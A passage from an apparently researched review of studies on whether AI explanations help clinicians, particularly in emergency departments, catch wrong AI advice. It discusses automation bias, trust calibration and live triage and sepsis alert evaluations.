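| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

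The written explanation did better overall because the AI was right for 10 of every 12 images. Compared with the prediction alone, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If these effects held at other levels of AI accuracy, the text would help more than it hurt only when the AI was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3).

Physicians did not follow this pattern. The preprint reports that AI improved their accuracy by 25.8 points when they saw only the prediction, and by 17.7 points with a written explanation. Zewe's MIT News article on the published version, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, says clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That was true of the participants, but the 8.1-point gap could easily be due to chance, because the preprint's 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points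 worse with the explanation to 4.4 points better. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same gains for the published version and also reports that the difference was not significant.

The published abstract describes experienced physicians as resilient because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy, but this doesn't show that they rejected the AI's errors. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, since they had a photograph but no history or examination. A physician who already has the wrong diagnosis loses no accuracy by switching to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

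A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task gives better evidence that experience helps. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. Written explanations also made physicians' confidence match their accuracy more closely, even when the AI was wrong.

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the AI's answer. Some made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw it from the start and later reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. The researchers called participants deferential if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. Showing the AI's answer first made deference more common in most groups. The largest increase among physicians, 19 percentage points, was in those who saw written explanations.

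Each of the eight combinations of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so a 19-point difference amounts to about four people. Order also made no significant difference to participants' final accuracy. The published abstract fits these numbers better than the other accounts do, because it says only that showing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stick with the first answer one sees. The preprint's abstract says that showing the AI first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead researcher's department, is also less cautious and describes physicians as noticeably more likely to defer.

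### Physicians who had something to lose

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues. The 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The physicians could usually diagnose these cases correctly with good advice. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

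Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on a scale that covered their diagnoses, evidence and next steps. Those given flawed recommendations scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points on average. The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the flawed group.

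These physicians had training, plenty of time and no obligation to look at the advice. Emergency physicians often have none of these advantages, so the result is worrying for them, even though the trial was small and half of the recommendations in the flawed group were wrong. The trial shows that wrong advice from a language model can mislead physicians who know a good deal about AI. It does not show that the written reasoning misled them, because it compared good advice with bad advice rather than advice with and without an explanation.

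### When the text is true but the diagnosis is wrong

The experiment by Kayser and colleagues made that comparison. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, which makes them more like emergency physicians than Spitzer's participants were. Each participant judged whether a suggested finding was present on 80 X-rays. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. They came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

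Across all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with a heat map alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They spent about 43 seconds on each X-ray with text, compared with 36 seconds with no explanation, so the extra time did not keep them from being misled.

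Three radiologists had also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct. This accuracy mattered a great deal, but it did not always help. When the suggested finding was wrong and the text was comparatively accurate, participants were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. For example, the text might correctly describe a hazy area in the lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. A doctor who checks the X-ray will find the hazy area and may take it as confirmation of bleeding.

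Explanations helped when correct findings came with accurate explanations and wrong findings came with poor ones. In those cases, participants who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than those who saw no explanation. Text alone gave no such benefit. This may be because the heat map lets a doctor see whether the text and the model's output refer to the same part of the lung.

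A hospital can't show explanations only when their quality matches that of the advice, because it would first have to know which advice was wrong. It could test how often the two match before buying a tool. It shouldn't rely on asking doctors which format they prefer, because participants in this experiment ranked text alone highest on average and heat maps alone lowest. They also thought the tool with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same model to make predictions.

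### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because their readers differed in expertise. Spitzer's radiologists, working in their own specialty, accepted less than a third of the wrong diagnoses that came with written steps. Lay people had little knowledge to check the text against, and it misled them most. Dermatologists may gain more from explanations than Xu's primary care physicians did. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists averaged 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone. With the explanations, 34 of them did better, but 20 did worse.

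Where emergency physicians fall between these groups depends on the patient. They know asthma and ketoacidosis well enough to catch both ChatGPT Health errors. With an unusual rash or a subtle CT finding, they may be closer to the primary care physicians in Xu's study.

Layout also seems to matter. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses falsely appears complete, so a physician stops looking for a sixth. This is a particular concern in emergency medicine, where it is natural to ask for a list of possible diagnoses. The list may also have done poorly because GPT-4 was less accurate in that format, since its first choice was right in only 13 of 20 cases.

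Asking for the case against the answer may work better than asking for more diagnoses. Palod and colleagues showed difficult mathematics and science problems to high school graduates who mostly couldn't solve them, with 25 people for each type of explanation. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. The figures they report imply the following:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
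|---|---:|---:|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues describe the full reasoning text as persuasive but not informative. That seems too harsh, because the text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. Giving arguments for and against was the only format that noticeably lowered acceptance of wrong answers, but the difference was 6 points and could be chance in groups this small. None of the participants were clinicians, but the format would be simple to try in a hospital. For the breathless woman, the software would have to write the best case against pneumonia as well as the case for it.

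Physicians who commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with, as the intensive care physicians did when they chose a dose first, but they may benefit less from the AI's suggestion. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. At triage, a nurse may also have no time to make their own judgement first. It therefore makes most sense to ask physicians for their own diagnosis first when they have enough information to make one and a wrong answer would be dangerous.

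The effect of explanations also depends on the AI's accuracy. Spitzer and Xu both tested explanations from versions of GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. When a model is more accurate, explanations that make physicians more willing to accept its answers will usually raise their accuracy, as in the earlier example of annotated advice. But the remaining errors may become harder to catch, because a better model is also likely to write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers.

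Whether a physician catches those errors may depend on the kind of facts in the text. If the model writes that the breathless woman's heart rate is normal, her physician can take her pulse and find it is 120. Her fever and cough are just as easy to check, but confirming them doesn't rule out a clot. A more useful rationale would state which findings would count against pneumonia and whether anyone has looked for them. In her case, that would prompt the physician to examine her calf for signs of a clot.

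## Do explanations make clinicians' trust match the AI's reliability?

Most of the experiments so far tested how clinicians respond to individual outputs. But a physician who uses a triage tool on every shift also forms an opinion of the tool itself, and that opinion affects how closely they check its next output. Developers often hope that explanations will increase clinicians' trust in the tool, but more trust benefits patients only if the tool is reliable enough to justify it.

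### Trust, reliance and calibration

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is a behaviour, measured by how much the AI's advice changes a clinician's decisions. Both can be high even when the AI is unreliable. Trust calibration means matching one's trust to how reliable the AI is, both overall and case by case.

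Suppose physicians in each of two emergency departments make the right decision for 80 of 100 patients without AI. One department buys a tool that is right for 95 of them, and the other buys a tool that is right for 60. If explanations persuade both groups to follow their tool every time, correct decisions rise to 95 in the first department and fall to 60 in the second, but a survey might find the same increase in trust in both. Even the physicians with the better tool now follow five wrong outputs, some of which they might otherwise have caught.

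Clinicians' stated opinions of an AI can also differ from how much they rely on it. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some versions of an AI's advice than in the Centor score, a checklist for strep throat, yet they were more likely to agree with the AI. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians preferred the reasoning shown by OpenAI's o3 model in 265 cases, but ranked its answer as the one they would most rely on in only 153 of them.

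When the advice is a number, researchers often measure reliance by weight on advice, the share of the distance from a first estimate to the AI's that a clinician moves:

weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

For example, the breathless woman's physician puts her chance of needing intensive care at 40%, sees that the AI's estimate is 60%, and revises theirs to 50%. The weight is (40 − 50)/(40 − 60) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the physician didn't change their estimate, and 1 means they adopted the AI's. The weight is negative if they move away from the AI's estimate and greater than 1 if they go past it.

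Researchers can't calculate the weight when a clinician's first estimate equals the AI's. Like the measure in the first sepsis dosing experiment, it also shows only how far the clinician moved, not whether the move was an improvement.

### Explanations with meaningless contents

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) tested how explanations affected 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians at a large Vienna hospital. Each physician had four hours to review the paper records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, and gave a second estimate. The physician then chose between intensive care and palliative care, knowing that the pandemic had left resources short.

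The researchers told the physicians that two AI systems would help them, one for each patient. In fact, both systems gave the same predefined estimates, and the only difference was that one added a chart of the factors that had supposedly mattered most. Some of the factors were fictional, and the researchers had generated all the values at random.

The typical weight on advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across both systems, physicians kept their first estimate in 30% of cases and typically moved about halfway to the computer's estimate in the rest. But in February 2023, at least seven months after the sessions, physicians who remembered the systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at 7 out of 10 and in the other at 4.

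The extra trust was unwarranted, because the explaining system's estimates were no better and its explanations were meaningless. Recalled trust is weaker evidence than the weights, because it depends on memory and leaves out everyone who had forgotten. Trust ratings can still be related to behaviour, since physicians who reported more trust in the software overall immediately after the sessions had tended to move further towards its estimates (a correlation of 0.56).

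Laxar and colleagues report that some of the physicians questioned items in the explanations, so not all of them ignored the charts. Their doubts may have cancelled out greater reliance among other physicians. The experiment had no group with a sound explanation, so it can't show whether one would have changed physicians' estimates.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared sound explanations with meaningless ones. Their system recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes and lists up to ten reasons. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first without AI, then with the recommended dose, and finally with the dose and the reasons, with at least a week between rounds.

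The participants' average error, compared with doses chosen by three specialists, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose, and 0.89 when they also saw the reasons for it. The improvement from adding reasons was not statistically significant. Average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49. Because the three conditions always came in the same order, familiarity with the cases may explain part of both trends.

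For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanations with faulty ones. They shuffled the contributions among the factors, so a high blood sugar might appear as a reason to give *less* insulin. Specialists checked that none of the shuffled explanations made medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the swap, and the recommended doses still came from the same model.

The system helped clinicians less when its explanations were faulty, and sometimes made their performance worse, especially among the four junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians use at least some of an explanation's content. If they had responded only to the presence of an explanation, shuffling its content would have made no difference. However, the result is tentative because the study included only eight clinicians and ten cases.

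Clinicians may have paid more attention to the content of the explanations in the insulin study because the reasons were easier to judge. Anyone who prescribes insulin knows which way blood sugar should change the dose, but how much each factor should affect a critically ill patient's chance of survival is much harder to judge. The Vienna physicians also typically spent only about three minutes on each patient.

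Clinicians can respond to an explanation's content without catching the AI's errors. A clinician who rejected a good dose because the reasons for it were absurd would have acted sensibly and still harmed the patient. He and colleagues also measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the loss may be clinicians becoming less confident, which would be a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation.

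### When studies report more trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies from various fields and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI was and how much people trusted it. The evidence from clinicians is more mixed. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations raised trust in five, had no clear effect in three, and could either raise or lower it in two, depending on the explanation.

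These counts give only a rough picture. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians. The studies also measured different things. One survey asked 295 physicians in Taiwan about their intention to use AI, while a study of 13 radiologists treated confidence in their own readings as a sign of trust.

More importantly, none of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would have been appropriate, so a rise in trust could mean either that clinicians had stopped unreasonably doubting a good tool or that they had come to trust a bad one too much. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a study of 41 physicians and pharmacists who prescribed chemotherapy. The participants accepted recommendations more readily when explanations were included, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect recommendations.

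An earlier study by the same team gives two possible reasons for this. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they found them too long, redundant or irrelevant. Others misunderstood them, or read them only to confirm what they already thought. A physician who has decided that the breathless woman has pneumonia could likewise notice "fever" in the list and read no further.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants followed correct advice more often with explanations (74.6%) than without (69.9%), but they did not override wrong advice more often (37.7% with explanations and 40.0% without). Afroogh and colleagues cite an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence. When the AI in that experiment was wrong, people performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

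However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, counts 11 in which clinicians' trust was well matched to the AI's competence. In one of these, which included both correct and incorrect recommendations, clinicians did better overall with explanations than without. But the review also lists this study among three that found over-reliance or related biases. As in the earlier example of annotated advice, the overall score could have risen even if clinicians caught no more of the AI's errors.

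Researchers measure trust much more often than safety. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that explanations had a positive effect on trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it. Only six studies measured safety; two found a benefit and two found harm. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that only five of the studies it reviewed measured clinicians' performance, attitudes and decisions together. Most of the others therefore can't show whether clinicians who trusted the AI more also followed it more, and whether they were right to.

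### The same explanations can help one clinician and hinder another

Nicolson and colleagues measured trust, reliance and accuracy in the same people. They asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant looked at 65 images three times: without AI, with the AI's estimate, and with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and matched them to similar parts of images from the model's training data.

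The AI's estimates cut the average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3, but this further change was not significant. With explanations, weight on advice, which measures how far participants moved their estimates toward the AI's, went from 0.65 to 0.71, and agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0 out of 5. Neither change was significant, but participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

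Participants varied widely around these averages. With the explanations, six of the ten made smaller errors and four made larger ones, with changes ranging from 7.1 days smaller to 4.6 days larger. One participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by about a week. Another wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Their agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error grew by 4.4 days.

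Age, experience and attitude to AI did not predict who would benefit from explanations, although ten people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Participants who said afterwards that the explanations were helpful did tend to have improved. That link may not hold elsewhere, because in the eye-tracking study of intensive care physicians, ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not match how much the physicians looked at it.

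The study also offers a new way to judge reliance when the answer is a number and there is no clear line between right and wrong. It compares the AI's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. The clinician should have moved towards the AI's estimate if it was closer to the truth than their own, but not if it was further away.

Suppose a fetus is 30 weeks old and a sonographer's first estimate is 28 weeks:

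| AI's estimate | Sonographer's final estimate | Classification |
|---:|---:|---|
| 29 weeks | 29 weeks | Appropriate reliance |
| 29 weeks | 28 weeks | Under-reliance |
| 33 weeks | 28 weeks | Appropriate reliance |
| 33 weeks | 30 weeks | Over-reliance |

The last row shows a drawback of the measure. The AI was off by three weeks and the sonographer by two, so the move counts as over-reliance even though the final estimate is exactly right. When the two estimates err in opposite directions, moving toward the AI's can improve the sonographer's even if the AI's is less accurate. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows whether relying on the AI was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

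By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, and the difference was again not significant. With explanations, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. The AI's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying it than by using it as they did. They were at a disadvantage because sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye. An emergency physician reading a familiar kind of scan might have better reasons for disagreeing with the AI.

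### Why experience may not correct misplaced trust

Explanations might matter less if clinicians could learn how reliable a tool is by using it. A triage nurse who sees hundreds of outputs and finds out what happened to the patients should eventually notice if the tool is often wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this kind of learning in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total.

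Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it.

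Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating for both groups |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experiment 1: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

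The physicians believed the labels despite the recoveries they had seen, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. Only the 105 physicians in the first experiment rated the AI itself, and they gave its reliability an average of 3.65 out of 5. Neither these ratings nor their general attitude to AI predicted how they used the drug.

Experience failed partly because the physicians' own choices shaped what they saw. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 19 of the 30 would have recovered. They gave it to about 17 of those labelled less sensitive, so about 14 would have recovered. The group labelled highly sensitive had more recoveries only because more of its patients got the drug. To see that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the recovery rates of treated patients in the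 two groups.

Vinas and colleagues relate this to confirmation bias, because the physicians mostly used the drug where they expected it to work. They also point to causal illusion, which is seeing cause and effect where there is none. When most patients get a drug and most recover, the drug appears to work, and a physician who rarely withholds it seldom sees patients recover without it.

Something similar could happen in an emergency department. If a tool labels the breathless woman as low risk for a clot and her physician therefore doesn't order a scan, nobody finds a clot that day and the label seems correct. If she collapses at home and goes to another hospital, her physician may never hear about it.

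The experiments were much simpler than real practice, though. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had no history or test results to compare with the label. The researchers also didn't tell them whether anyone had validated the AI, so deferring to it may have been reasonable at first. Their ratings of the drug are harder to excuse, because they had seen whether each of 60 patients recovered.

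The AI gave no explanations, so the experiments can't show whether they would have helped. A list of reasons for each label probably wouldn't have revealed the fault, because it wouldn't have included recoveries. A running count of recoveries with and without the drug in each group would have been more useful. *Do as AI say* suggests another approach, in which physicians would practise on test cases selected to show an AI's strengths and weaknesses. The correct answers to these cases are already known, so what physicians learn doesn't depend on whom they chose to treat.

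### Explanations that clinicians like

A hospital choosing between types of explanation may ask its clinicians which they prefer. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked five emergency physicians and five infectious disease specialists this question in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* The study was part of ALFABETO, a project at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. The project's models predict whether a COVID-19 patient who comes to the emergency department needs admission or can go home. This is one of the few studies to report separate results for emergency physicians.

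Each clinician saw ten real cases with three explanations: a SHAP list, a small decision tree fitted to similar patients, and a Bayesian network, which links factors by their probabilities and is meant to be readable without a separate explanation. They rated how easy each one was to understand and how much it helped them decide, and SHAP scored highest on both. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of cases, but the emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency physician said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency physicians use.

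Half of the 100 predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were wrong. They still agreed with 86% on average. Even if they agreed with all 50 correct predictions, they also agreed with at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The two clinicians who had described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90%.

This may not be serious over-reliance, because "wrong" here means that the prediction differed from what the hospital did during the pandemic. Some patients were probably borderline, so a physician could reasonably have made either choice. Bergomi and colleagues also had no comparison group without explanations, and the clinicians saw all three formats before saying whether they agreed. The study therefore shows that clinicians can like an explanation and still accept many questionable predictions, but it doesn't show that SHAP or any other format caused them to accept those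 predictions.

The chest X-ray experiment by Kayser and colleagues gave more direct evidence that the explanations people like aren't always the ones that help them. Participants preferred text to heat maps, even though text misled them more when the AI was wrong. By contrast, internal and emergency medicine physicians in the experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues made more accurate diagnoses with annotated X-rays, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they didn't find the advice noticeably more trustworthy or useful.

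Bergomi and colleagues recommend that future studies record clinicians' decisions before and after they see each type of explanation. Researchers could then check whether emergency physicians reject more wrong predictions when they see the decision tree or merely find it familiar.

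## What happens in a working emergency department?

In most experiments so far, clinicians considered one case at a time, with no other patients waiting. In a working department, nurses and physicians have to divide their attention between an explanation and everything else they need to read. Studies of live tools can show whether patients do better when staff have AI, but most compare AI with no AI, so they provide much less evidence about what the explanations add.

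### Triage tools that give a reason

Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing ran one of the better-designed live tests. *Development and validation of a practical machine-learning triage algorithm* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a model designed to detect one dangerous kind of undertriage. China's triage scale has four levels, and patients in levels 3 and 4 wait their turn. The model estimates which of them will need the resuscitation room within 24 hours.

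The researchers randomly chose 30 of 60 days in March and April 2020 for using the model, and nurses worked as usual on the other 30. When the model flagged a patient, SHAP values showed the triage nurse how much each item, such as age or heart rate, had raised or lowered the predicted risk. The nurse then called a supervising physician, who decided where the patient should go.

| | Days without the AI | Days with the AI |
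|---|---:|---:|
| Patients | 8,839 | 7,936 |
| Critically ill patients missed at triage | 110 (1.2%) | 72 (0.9%) |
| Nurses' calls to a physician | 1,836 | 2,283 |

Calls rose by 24.3% on the AI days, which had fewer patients, so calls per 100 patients rose more, from about 21 to 29. If the AI days had matched the rates of the ordinary days, they would have had about 99 missed patients and 1,650 calls. The tool therefore led to roughly 24 extra calls for each critically ill patient it kept from being missed. That seems a reasonable trade-off, although the numbers are small enough that the true benefit could be close to zero or about twice as large.

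Liu, Gao and colleagues think the displayed reasons gave nurses the confidence to interrupt a busy physician. They may be right, but nurses were supposed to call whenever the model flagged someone, so an alert without reasons might have produced the same calls. The study compared AI plus reasons with no AI, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the flags. The paper also doesn't report how often nurses or physicians disagreed with a flag.

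The reasons also had a large gap because the developers left out breathing rate, temperature and the patient's main complaint, which were too often missing from triage records or recorded inconsistently. For the breathless woman, the list could include her age and oxygen level, but not her fast breathing or her main complaint, shortness of breath. This may matter less than it seems, since the nurse can see both.

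*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025) summarises a much larger study by R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues, which covered more than 170,000 patients at three emergency departments in the northeastern United States between 2020 and 2023. Their tool suggested a level on the Emergency Severity Index and displayed a short written justification. The nurse marked whether they agreed, then assigned their own level.

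With the tool, nurses put nearly 50% more patients in the two least urgent levels, almost 20% fewer in the middle level and almost 9% fewer in the most urgent group. They still identified more of the patients who went on to need intensive care or die in hospital, so they seem to have become better at telling urgent patients from less urgent ones, rather than more cautious. Patients also moved through the department faster. The biggest change was for high-urgency patients, whose wait before going to critical care fell by more than two hours.

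These effects are large, but the patient-flow results compare the six months before the tool was introduced with the six months after, so the different seasons or other changes during that time could have contributed. The researchers also did not follow patients after they left the emergency department. Some of Taylor's collaborators on AI triage have a commercial interest in it. *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a related paper that Taylor co-wrote, lists three authors at the company Beckman Coulter Diagnostics.

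This study can't isolate the effect of the justification either, because it came with the recommendation. Unlike the Beijing study, it recorded whether nurses agreed with the AI. *What if AI ran ER triage?* doesn't give the overall share of recommendations that nurses rejected, but it reports that nurses who often agreed with the AI generally did better than the AI alone, while those who rarely agreed always did worse than it.

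The same pattern would appear if nobody looked at the AI, so it does not show that nurses should agree with the AI more often. Suppose a yes-or-no triage question has one right answer, and the AI gets it right for 80 of 100 patients. One nurse is right for 95 and another for 70, and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. The first nurse will agree with the AI for 77 patients (0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × 20) and the second for 62 (0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 20). The better nurse agrees more often because both she and the AI are usually right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their high-agreement nurses may simply have had better clinical judgement.

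### Sepsis alerts and the reasons nobody has time to read

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, is a sepsis alert with unusually good data on patient outcomes. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 physicians and nurses at a 285-bed community hospital whose emergency department had been using the alert for 11 months when the study began.

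TREWS estimates the risk of sepsis from a patient's history and changing measurements. Staff respond by entering their own evaluation on a page in the electronic record. The system also shows how much different measurements count in the model (feature importance), but clinicians had little time to explore this. Several wrongly assumed that TREWS checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert did.

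The clinicians still used the system, and told the interviewers that understanding its logic in an individual case would not change their decisions. They had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how the developers had tested it. One emergency physician wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled the department's own.

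At the clinicians' request, the developers had also designed TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before sending an alert, which may have helped more than the list of factors. Waiting gives up some warning time, but a nurse can then find something to check at the bedside or in the blood results. An alert that arrives hours before any symptom might leave the nurse with nothing to check it against, even if its explanation is excellent.

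Clinicians did not accept the alerts blindly. Staff at five hospitals entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, though for only 53% within the first hour. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated and declined to confirm it in the other 62%. The 62% includes both justified and mistaken rejections, and it doesn't measure whether the displayed reasons helped staff distinguish correct alerts from false ones.

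The outcome study, by Adams and colleagues, covered more than 590,000 patient encounters, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, and 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The relative reduction was 18.7%, which implies roughly 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18.

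If the alert caused that difference, it is very valuable, but nobody randomised the clinicians' responses. A physician with three other sick patients may be late both to confirm an alert and to order antibiotics. Obvious cases of sepsis may also get a faster response than confusing ones. The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients, but such adjustments rarely capture how busy a department was. The comparison also can't show whether explanations helped, because clinicians in both groups had the same display.

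An explanation could do little by itself for a less accurate alert, such as the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals have used. In an outside evaluation, the model found only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were for patients who had sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's failures. A nurse could reasonably stop opening alerts when about seven in eight are false, and would then miss the explanations in the correct ones too.

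### What clinicians want to see in an alert

In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) asked seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units what they would want from explanations. The clinicians looked at a desktop prototype that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three factors that contributed most to the prediction. For each of two patients, the researchers showed them conflicting lists from two explanation methods.

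For one patient, the first method listed as its main factor the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alarm, while the second method left that sign out. The clinicians were not very concerned. Several said they would examine the patient whatever the list contained, and six of the 14 said in one way or another that they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

That attitude is sensible when an alert only prompts clinicians to look at the patient. The same attitude would be riskier toward advice to do less, such as a low triage priority, because there may then be no examination to correct a bad reason. The researchers also chose only cases in which the prediction was correct, so the interviews can't show how the clinicians would have reacted to a false alert with a persuasive list, or whether a strange list would have warned them.

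Their requests were practical:

- ten wanted useful clinical data such as trends in vital signs, delivered in time to act on
- nine wanted the patient's history and other illnesses taken into account
- seven wanted explanations to be short and optional
- six wanted the tool to state how certain it was or warn of possible bias.

For the breathless woman, "oxygen down from 95% to 90% in two hours" would meet the first request better than "oxygen: +5 points".

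Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less as clinicians gain experience of its performance. None of the 14 participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work, so they were mostly predicting how they would behave. The TREWS interviews support the conclusion, since those clinicians had used their alert for months and rarely relied on its feature importance. Familiarity is a sound basis for trust in an alert that staff can check against the patient within the hour. But in the drug experiment by Vinas and colleagues, physicians became familiar with a useless AI without noticing that it was useless.

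### A tool that physicians stop opening

The evaluation of SHAKED, a system of language models, shows a problem with making explanations optional, because emergency physicians opened the system less and less as their shifts went on. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of one emergency department. Physicians in one unit had the tool, and the other unit worked as usual.

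Yesil reports that experts judged 99 of 100 of the tool's sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and that the researchers found no adverse events. With a sample of that size, the true rate of inappropriate outputs could still be as high as about 5 in 100. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations with other specialties took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

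Over the four weeks, use fell from 68% to 30%. Separately, each further hour on shift lowered the odds that a physician would open the tool by 28% (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83). These odds multiply:

odds after h hours = 0.72ʰ × odds at the start

If a physician has a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift, the starting odds are 60/40, or 1.5. The formula then gives these chances, assuming the effect is the same every hour:

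| Hours into the shift | Chance of opening the tool |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 4 | 29% |
| 6 | 17% |
| 8 | 10% |

Given the confidence interval, the last figure could be anywhere from 3% to 25%. The starting figure of 60% is invented, but any plausible starting figure gives a steep fall.

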